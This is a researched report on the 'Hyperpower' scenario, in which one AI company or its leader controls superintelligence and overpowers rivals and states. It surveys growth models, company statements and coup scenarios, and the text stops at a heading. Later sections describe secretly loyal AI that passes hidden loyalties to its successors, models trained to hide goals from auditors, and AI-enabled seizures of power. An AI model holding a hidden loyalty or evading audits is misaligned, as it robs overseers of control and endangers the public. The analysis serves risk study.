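# The Hyperpower scenario: one company or leader in control of superintelligence, and whether it would take AGI

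## What the Hyperpower scenario claims

In the Hyperpower scenario, a company or the person who runs it controls the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and becomes too strong for competitors and governments to check. Such a company or leader would be a Hyperpower. The most likely candidates are frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. None of them is a Hyperpower in late 2026. The three had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years when *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) described how one of them might pull away.

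Whether that could happen depends partly on how capable AI has to become first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, although definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Writers who take the scenario seriously usually assume one or the other, though they may not need to.

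### A chain of three claims

The scenario breaks down into three claims:

1. One group controls the most capable AI.
2. That control lets the group disable its competitors.
3. The group can then shape government decisions, or override them.

All three have to be true for a Hyperpower to exist, and evidence for one of them may tell us little about the others.

Controlling an AI system means deciding who may use it, what it does and whose orders it follows. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe several ways one group could gain sole control of the best systems. It could build up a lead gradually, jump ahead in an intelligence explosion (very fast progress that results when AI does the research that produces better AI), or take control suddenly by hacking the systems or giving them particular loyalties. A group could also gain control through hardware,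 since AI needs compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run models), and a few companies hold most of it.

Some company always has the best model, so being ahead means little unless the lead is large. A lead can be measured in time or in capability. The time lead is how many months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. A three-month lead produces a small capability gap when AI improves slowly and a large one when it improves fast, which is why Cotra expects a few months to matter far more once AI speeds up AI research.

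The second claim, about competitors, could come true without an attack. A company could get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody wants their products, or buy up the compute they depend on. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself until followers can no longer catch up. A more aggressive company could hack its rivals or sabotage their data centres. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to competitors and users, works against all of this. Rivals copy methods and hire each other's staff, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

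The claim about government is the hardest to support, because states have courts, police and armies. Cotra sketches two ways a company might get around them. Law enforcement and the military might come to rely on one company's AI, because nothing else could defend against AI that strong, while the AI took its orders from the chief executive. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military. The second way looks harder for a company than for a country, given a distinction in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first part of a blog series on how an AI lead could turn into world domination. A state can show a weapon openly to frighten others into backing down, but an AI company's secret drone swarm is useful only while the state does not know about it.

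In either case the company would depend on an AI workforce, meaning many copies of AI systems doing work that would otherwise need employees, officials or soldiers. People in those jobs can refuse orders, leak documents or walk out. Their ability to do so is part of the counterpower, the combined means that others could use to restrain a company or its leader. Regulators, courts, suppliers, rival firms and foreign states are also sources of counterpower.

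### How much power, and in whose hands

"Dominance" can mean two different things. In the weaker outcome, competitors cannot catch up and one company regularly gets the public policy it wants, but the state could still overrule it. In the stronger outcome, no competitor, state or coalition could overrule the company or its leader. Only the stronger outcome produces a Hyperpower. The weaker one matters because it is much easier to reach, and a company that had reached it would be well placed to reach the stronger one. The two may also be hard to tell apart from outside, since the difference shows only when a government seriously tries to overrule the company.

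Stead and Hobbs define an even stricter "extreme" case, with three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company could be a Hyperpower without meeting the second condition. It would count if no one could check it, even if it behaved well and planned to hand its power back.

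It also matters whether the power belongs to a company or to one person. Today a board can usually dismiss its chief executive, and he needs executives and engineers to carry out his decisions. Stead and Hobbs compare this to the coalition of generals and senior officials that every head of state has needed, and they argue that loyal AI systems could weaken both kinds of coalition by letting a leader act without them. A company's power could then pass to its leader without any change in who owns the shares. It is also possible that no government can restrain a company but its board can still fire its leader.

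*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are best read as a ranking of the risks. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, so they don't show whether less capable AI would be enough to take this kind of control.

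### An AI that obeys

In the Hyperpower scenario, the AI does as it is told, and the danger comes from the people it obeys. Much other writing about AI risk concerns systems that escape human control. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares the two threats. Both start with superhuman AI and end with a seizure of power. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, takes power for itself, while an AI controlled by a small group takes power for that group.

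Expert opinion more widely is split in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one camp the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine largely shares those expectations about the speed and strength of AI but holds that humanity will lose control of it. The stronger outcome therefore depends on a technical premise that is easy to overlook, that the company can steer its superintelligence. If it cannot, it does not become a Hyperpower, and everyone faces the loss of control that the extinction doctrine predicts. The dominance doctrine is also mostly about countries, above all the United States and China. A company faces an added difficulty because it sits inside a state that can tax, raid or nationalise it.

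Amadori and colleagues describe a third camp, the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to overpower everyone else. Some of them still fear an extreme concentration of wealth and power. A person can therefore worry about this weaker outcome while thinking that talk of superintelligence is overblown.

People can also lose power without any company or leader seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this protection weakens as AI replaces people in one role after another. This gradual loss could overlap with a seizure of power, though, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on influencing policy, and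 to grow richer as a result.

### Three meanings of "it requires AGI"

People often say that a company could become this powerful only with AGI. They may mean any of three things, so people who argue about it can easily be discussing different claims.

One meaning is that only generally capable systems could give a company enough power. A good reason to think so is that, to replace the officials, soldiers and engineers who might refuse a leader's orders, a company would need AI that can do all of their jobs, which comes close to the definition of AGI. But some kinds of power look narrower. The paths that *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out to examine include cyberweapons, drone swarms, biological weapons and social engineering, and a system could be very good at breaking into networks but very bad at running a ministry. It is less clear whether a narrow strength like that could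 ever beat a state, and in the blog's own scenario there is a superintelligence behind the weapons.

The claim that this would take AGI can also mean that only AI able to automate AI research would give one company a large enough lead. Amadori and colleagues reason that human experts currently limit how fast AI research can go, but once AI does most or all of that research, the best available AI sets the pace, so the company that owns it improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. However, this only requires AI that is very good at AI research, which is one kind of intellectual work, and such AI might arrive before AGI. OpenAI lists an automated AI researcher among its three main goals, thinks AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and speaks of the "post-AGI world" as still to come. AGI also would not guarantee a large lead. If several companies reached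 it within weeks of one another, and progress did not then speed up, none would be far ahead.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as AGI, and people may disagree about this even if they agree on everything the models can do. Some would already call the strongest models of late 2026 AGI. They can point to models that find critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and to OpenAI's internal work on proving hard problems in mathematics. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, discussed both in the Cheeky Pint interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Others reserve the term for systems that could take over most human work. The first group can say that AGI has arrived and no Hyperpower has followed, while the second will reply that the scenario has not yet been tested.

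The table gives a first guess at which claims depend on which meaning, and this guess still has to be checked against the evidence. The table has no column for the verbal dispute because settling it would not change any of the answers.

| Claim | Does it need AI general enough to give the power? | Does it need AI that automates AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| One group controls the most capable AI | No | Not for a small lead; perhaps for a large and lasting one |
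| That control disables competitors | Perhaps not, if money, compute or hacking is enough | Probably, if the company has to outrun them |
| The group shapes or overrides government | Probably not to shape policy; probably yes to override a state | Only if the government could otherwise get AI just as good from someone else |

### Where the name and the idea come from

The word "hyperpower" is older than the scenario. Hubert Védrine, who became French foreign minister in 1997, called the United States a *hyperpuissance*. In a 2013 interview reprinted by the French teaching site Kartable, he said that he had been the first to use the term, in 1998, because "superpower" was too closely tied to the Cold War. *Lonely Superpower or Unapologetic Hyperpower?* (Nossal, 1999) cites a February 1998 article in the magazine *Jeune Afrique*. Védrine meant supremacy in every field at once. He named the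 economy, technology, language and culture in a speech that The Irish Times reported in *French Minister urges greater UN role to counter US "hyperpower"*.

Nossal, a political scientist, turned the label into a category for a state separated from all others by an unbridgeable gap in capacity. He also observed that most governments gave way under sustained American pressure because they did not want to sour relations. In the weaker outcome, public policy would bend to a company in a similar way. The stronger outcome goes well beyond what Védrine had in mind. In his 2008 interview *What the New Geopolitical World Really Looks Like*, he insisted that the word had never meant omnipotence or invulnerability. "Hyperpower" is not an established term for an AI company, and this report uses it simply as a label.

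The idea that one actor could win everything through AI developed separately. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the political side in 2005 with the concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he added the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Neither term refers specifically to companies. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a treaty among countries that strongly punished defectors could give their joint leadership the same advantage without a war.

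That blog post also explains why the idea may fit current AI less well than it fitted the AI people once imagined. Early writers thought a system might go from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, so the first project to get there would have no close rivals. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would more plausibly take months or years, and several companies could advance at a similar pace.

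OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, might be the only company to reach AGI and would then control it. They soon began to worry about each other too. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he was asking for could give him absolute control. Their email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

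In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He favours the first, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The second, the "Demis plan", is named after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and would merge the leading companies' work in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called the third the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under that plan, the first developer to reach self-improving AI would use the economic power it gained to cut off everyone else's compute, or "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that most AI runs on.

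Altman said of the plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to the report quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). 龙's Chinese account of the report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that Altman said he included the plan only for completeness, and that some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its core members. The name fits only loosely, since Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt all competing and possibly unsafe projects in order to prevent a disaster, not to corner a market.

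Altman's remarks to staff show that the head of a frontier company considers control by one firm a possibility worth discussing with his employees. They cannot show that such a plan would work, and he has an obvious interest in making a rival's victory sound frightening. He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). OpenAI is therefore still in the race that could lead to the third endgame, even though Altman rejects that outcome. As reported, that endgame covers only the first two claims in the chain. It relies on self-improving AI for the lead and on money for the attack on competitors, and it leaves out what governments would do in the meantime.

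## Models of how a small lead becomes dominance

The leading AI companies are only months apart, so a Hyperpower could emerge only if something turned a small lead into a very large one. There are two main ideas about what that could be. One is that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so whoever has the best AI improves fastest. The other is increasing returns, the economists' term for cases where being bigger makes it easier to grow. Even without AI that does research, a company that is ahead earns more, so it can buy more chips, and it learns more from how people use its models.

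Models of these processes can show what conditions a lead would need to keep growing, but not whether those conditions hold, because the models' most important inputs are guesses.

### Why the same three months could matter more

Today's leads are small, but Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at "AI research parity" would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Parity is roughly the point at which AI is as good at AI research as human researchers are.

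She gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate her argument. If one company is three months ahead of another, its lead is worth three months of progress at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be worth 2.5 years of progress at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates a tenfold speedup with a historical example. If the technology of the last century had arrived ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have taken about three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. A rival three months behind would have been starting work when the bomb was dropped.

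The larger gap would open gradually. Suppose a company's research becomes ten times faster when its AI passes a certain level, and the leader reaches that level three months before the follower. During those three months, the leader moves at the new pace and the follower at the old one, so the capability gap grows from 0.25 to 2.5 years of progress. Once the follower reaches the same level, the two companies move equally fast. The follower is still three months behind, and the gap stays at 2.5 years of progress until progress slows and the follower closes it.

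So the leader has limited time to use its lead, and how much depends on what it wants to do. It would have three months for actions that work only while rivals lack a particular capability, such as breaking into networks that their AI cannot yet defend. If it only needs to stay well ahead of everyone else, it has as long as the fast progress lasts. In both cases, rivals eventually catch up unless the leader has used its lead to gain something they can't copy, such as ownership of most of the world's AI chips.

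This calculation assumes that each company speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can buy the same AI research assistant, the capability gap stays at 0.25 years of progress. The time lead shrinks, because at the new pace the follower needs only nine days to reach the leader's current level.

As one remedy, Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, which would let competitors do research with the leader's best AI. She also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but this would be difficult to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

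Whether research would speed up this much is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that it could, because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would grow at closer to AI's rate. The paper forecasts that this would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments least. AI research probably falls in between. Much of it is programming, but testing an idea often requires training a model, and a company has a limited number of chips.

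### When bigger also means faster

The second idea is easiest to see by comparing two kinds of growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that both grow at 3% a year stay in the same proportion for ever. But the growth rate might itself rise with size. The simplest equation for this is:

dY/dt = aY²

Y is the size of an economy, or of a company's research effort, and a is a constant that sets how fast it grows. The percentage growth rate is aY, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If Y₀ is the starting size, the size at time t is Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t). The table shows two competitors that start at 0.6 and 0.4, with a = 1.

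| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.5 |

By t = 1.5, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's has grown from 1.5 to 6. The follower still reaches each size 0.83 time units after the leader, so the time lead has not changed. Cotra's argument also has a constant time lead and a growing gap.

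The equation is only an illustration, because it makes the leader infinitely large at t = 5/3 (about 1.67). In practice, a shortage of energy, chips or raw materials would slow the leader long before then. Under any equation, though, a lead widens when the larger competitor grows at a higher percentage rate and narrows when the smaller one does, as often happens when followers can copy the leader.

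### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same equation to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The post gives two arguments that one country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

The first argument is that growth would accelerate after AGI. If AI and robots can do both intellectual and physical work, an economy can spend its output on making more of both, which produce more output, and so on. Output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history. To leave everyone else behind, the leading economy would eventually have to double every couple of years. Forethought finds this plausible but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

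Trade makes it harder for a small lead to become dominance. The equation treats each economy as if it grew alone, but economies that trade extensively grow more like a single unit. If a leader has 40% of world output and two other countries have 30% each, the leader would outgrow either one separately, but the two trading together would start at 60% and outgrow the leader. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that the US could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and points out that the US and its allies together already have more than half.

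No country is self-sufficient either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to learn to do all of them itself. Forethought thinks a country might still accept a sharp drop in output from ending trade if it grew fast enough to recover within months.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology diffuses, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Customers who buy access to an AI model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology by selling it, since AI is worth most where there are factories and workers to use it, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, if German workers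 learned from American AI how to build better robots in a German factory, those robots would be in Germany.

Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean blocking many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the US and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

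The second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. Even if every country claimed a share in proportion to its economy, a temporary lead could become permanent, because followers who eventually matched the leader's technology would still have less energy to run it on. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of the world economy could grab 90% of the solar system, and Forethought leaves that open.

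### What changes for a company

A company would start much further behind. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Forethought briefly discusses the case of a company in an appendix and describes two steps.

In the first step, the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and then use its lead to buy up most of the world's compute. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality. That would not be enough for dominance, because production also needs machines, buildings and robots.

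The second step is therefore to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Buying existing assets, even at $1 trillion a year, would be far too slow, so the company would need factories and robots that build more factories and robots. If it began with $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. But Forethought estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year, so the same growth would take nine years. Rivals would probably have caught up by then. Forethought adds in a later note in the post that the AI available just after an intelligence explosion might make much faster doubling possible. It concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but is unlikely to.

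A company's one advantage over a country would be that its single management can refuse sales that would spread its technology, while a government has to restrain many companies that want to sell. But a company cannot impose export controls on its rivals, and it has no territory, so it would keep its factories only as long as the governments of the countries where it built them allowed it. A company trying to become a Hyperpower would have to spend months or years building industrial strength in full view of a government that, as Forethought points out, would have strong national security reasons to step in.

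### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) offers the most detailed model of how a lead might sustain itself. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. He tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI technology is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two economies are equal on that measure.

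The leader begins with a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. From then on, these equations describe how the gaps change:

- Technology: dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)
- Deployment: dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = μy + λ₃h

Here x, z and h are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y is the gap in income. Negative λ terms represent everything that helps the follower catch up, such as imitation. A λ of −0.14 would halve the gap in five years if nothing else affected it. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

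The other terms link the three gaps. The leader learns from using its AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds back deployment (τ). The income gap is y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z), where k is the gap in other capital and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3.

Whether the follower catches up depends on which of these forces are stronger. If there is plenty of hardware, the gaps close when two conditions hold:

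- λ₁ + λ₂ < 0
- λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The first condition fails if AI improves itself strongly enough. The second fails if the leader learns so much from wider use, and gains so much more use as a result, that the follower cannot copy it fast enough. A lead can therefore keep growing even without an intelligence explosion.

For example, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.14, so their product is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the leader pulls away, though perhaps very slowly. With those numbers, a leader whose income starts 20% higher would be only about 80% ahead after twenty years.

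When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. If λ₁ is negative, this loop prevails when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). A chip shortage can protect the leader if only the leader can afford to end it. In this model, slow capital markets delay the growth of a lead but do not usually prevent it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. These shares depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in.

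Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, only 82 reached that gap, and in 80 of those the main cause was reinvesting income in hardware. Many of the runs in which the lead kept growing did not reach a hundredfold gap, and in those the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

A longer head start made little difference to whether the follower eventually caught up, but it made extreme gaps more common. Even with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop, far longer than the months that matter in Cotra's argument. Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips. The strongest package of such measures prevented a hundredfold gap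 in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

These results apply to companies only loosely. An economy mostly has to pay for hardware out of what it produces, but a company that falls behind may have funding from rich investors or a profitable parent, as Google DeepMind does, which weakens the reinvestment loop. Employees and ideas also move more easily between companies in the same city than between rival countries, which helps followers. However, Sytsma leaves out market power, which could help a leading company hold back competitors. He also assumes that AI can completely replace human labour, although he finds that relaxing this assumption would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

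### The argument over Anthropic

In August 2026, a public argument broke out over whether one AI company might come to dominate the whole economy. It started when the investor Gavin Baker repeated on the *All-In* podcast a remark that people he trusted had attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had supposedly said that Anthropic could one day be the last private company left.

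This was hearsay, Anthropic denied it, and there is no good basis for attributing the remark to Amodei. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker thanked him for setting the record straight, but said the larger problem was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. The company's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the alleged remark himself.

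Amodei's own posts on X are better evidence of what he thinks. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", mainly because of "the extreme implications of the scaling laws". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more compute and data. He thought releasing open-weight models would help a little but would mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Kahn also reports him saying that this view is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. In February, Fortune (2026) had quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was becoming concentrated.

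The scaling laws are a good reason to expect few frontier companies, but a weaker reason to expect just one. They make the best models extremely expensive, which keeps most competitors out. But each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute, so a company with twice the compute will usually have a better model, though not one so much better that nobody can compete. Amodei's argument would need something more to get from a few companies to one, such as AI that speeds up its own development.

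Sacks and Baker worried about a different route, through regulation. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. That could give a company a lasting advantage even with today's AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts smaller companies. He also favours pacing only the very best models while letting others catch up, which would shorten the leader's lead. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had obvious reasons to deny wanting to dominate the economy, but people can at least check whether the rules it supports match Amodei's description.

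*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* tries to explain why people at Anthropic might believe in such an outcome, although it infers those beliefs rather than documenting them. It argues that speed matters more than size. A company reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the people it threatens can recognise the danger and organise against it.

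The post also suggests that an AI company might avoid the usual limits on growth. Large organisations tend to become slow and hard to coordinate, which gives small competitors a chance, but AI agents could communicate and organise themselves so quickly that this problem mostly disappears. A commenter added that copies of the same AI may trust each other more than AIs from different companies do, which would favour one large company over several smaller ones. As an early sign of such growth, the post cites Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. That is extraordinary, but many companies grow fast when they are small compared with their market, and revenue alone doesn't show that competitors can no longer catch up.

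### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures that bear on whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI said its research organisation used the equivalent of 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a human researcher, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. OpenAI also said it had an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

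The figure measures how much work the agents do, so it does not mean that OpenAI's research is going three or four times as fast. People still decide what to study and judge the results, and any work that doesn't speed up soon becomes the bottleneck. For a company's research as a whole to go ten times faster, the work not done by AI could take no more than a tenth of the original time, even if AI did the rest instantly.

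Business Report describes OpenAI's next goal as an automated AI researcher that could generate research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, which would remove some of the remaining bottleneck. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist is worried enough about the pace to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. His concern suggests that people inside the company take the speed-up seriously, but it isn't evidence of how large the speed-up is.

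AI progress also tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, so some of the help from AI may only keep progress steady instead of speeding it up.

AI companies already use AI to improve their own work. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, Claude Code, and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. That saving is substantial given OpenAI's large computing bills, but it is far from a tenfold speed-up. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously.

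For the Hyperpower scenario, the most important thing to measure would be how much more AI speeds up research at some companies than at others. If every frontier company gets similar help at the same time, AI progress could become very fast without anyone pulling far ahead. The available figures measure different things, days of agent work at OpenAI and the share of code at Anthropic, so they can't show whether one company is speeding up more than another.

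### Which models depend on automated research

The models disagree less about AGI than they might seem to, because they need different things from AI.

| Model | What makes the lead grow | Does it need AI that automates AI research? | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The leader's research speeds up first | Yes | Not at the start |
| Forethought, one country | Output pays for more AI and robot workers | No | Yes, with capable robots |
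| Forethought, one company | A monopoly on AI, then factories that copy themselves | Probably, to gain the monopoly | Yes, with capable robots |
| Sytsma, with an intelligence explosion | Better AI improves AI faster | Largely | Assumed |
| Sytsma, without one | Income buys hardware, and use improves AI | No | Assumed, though weaker AI could drive the same loop |
| Amodei on scaling laws | Few can afford the compute | No | No |

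Even without AGI, increasing returns can make a leading company richer and harder to catch. But on their own they usually work slowly and leave rivals time to respond. They could plausibly lead to the weaker outcome, in which the state can still overrule the company. A sudden, overwhelming lead is much more likely to require AI that automates most AI research. A company that had such AI before AGI might soon be able to build AGI.

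None of these models shows how a dominant company could overpower a state. Forethought excludes military intervention, and Sytsma leaves open whether an economic advantage would become political or military power. A company could win the economic race and still depend on engineers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to help it do anything more.

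## Arguments and scenarios about replacing human cooperation

Writers who think a company could overpower a government usually argue that, with AI, the company would no longer need people who can refuse to help. They rely on political reasoning and invented scenarios because nobody has yet run an army or a ministry without people.

### Why rulers need people

Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. It has four steps:

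1. No ruler acts alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse, so a ruler cannot do things that too many of them oppose.
3. AI could eventually do their jobs, and its developers could make it obey one person.
4. A few people with such an AI workforce could then do things that almost everyone else opposes.

History supports the first two steps. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile that Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Armies depend on cooperation too. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, according to Davidson and colleagues.

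The third step is a prediction about technology. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI would make it much easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants more done has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organisations become hard to run. With AI, he could pay to run more copies of the system until he ran out of chips.

The fourth step has a gap, because a leader who no longer needs people may still be unable to defeat them. If a chief executive replaced all his staff with obedient AI, nobody inside the company could stop him, but the police could still arrest him. To become a Hyperpower, he would also have to take control of the state's forces, build stronger ones, or make officials unwilling to act against him. He would need better AI than his opponents, too. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would find it hard to take over a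 country if everyone had equally capable AI.

### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make it easier to seize power, one of which is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Heads of state pose the greatest danger here because they often already command the armed forces and can argue that military robots should follow their orders. A chief executive could demand the same obedience inside his company. In one of the paper's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then follow instructions that the engineers might have refused.

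AI could also be secretly loyal to one person, advancing that person's interests while appearing to work normally for a customer or a ministry. If each generation of AI helped to build the next, it could pass on this loyalty, so AI that a company had used only internally could lead to secretly loyal systems in an army years later. This is probably the most important of the three for the Hyperpower scenario, because it could give a company leader control of the state's forces.

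Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing. They expect this to become easier once AI does most of the technical work. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may not keep up if the company they audit has much better AI than they do.

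The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Human researchers at these companies need access to powerful models to do their work, but if AI replaces them, perhaps only the company's leaders will still have access. A chief executive could also insist on a version without safety restrictions or monitoring.

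Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to turn this access into military force. A company could hack an army's existing autonomous weapons or build its own. In their story of a private army, a company replaces all its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds a vast network of factories staffed by robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones, which he uses against military and government leaders.

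Under that plan, everyone would see the factories go up, and only their sudden conversion to weapons would be a surprise. The paper therefore recommends judging machinery by what it could produce, regardless of what its owners intend to make. A government that followed this advice might intervene long before the first drone was built.

### How capable the AI would have to be

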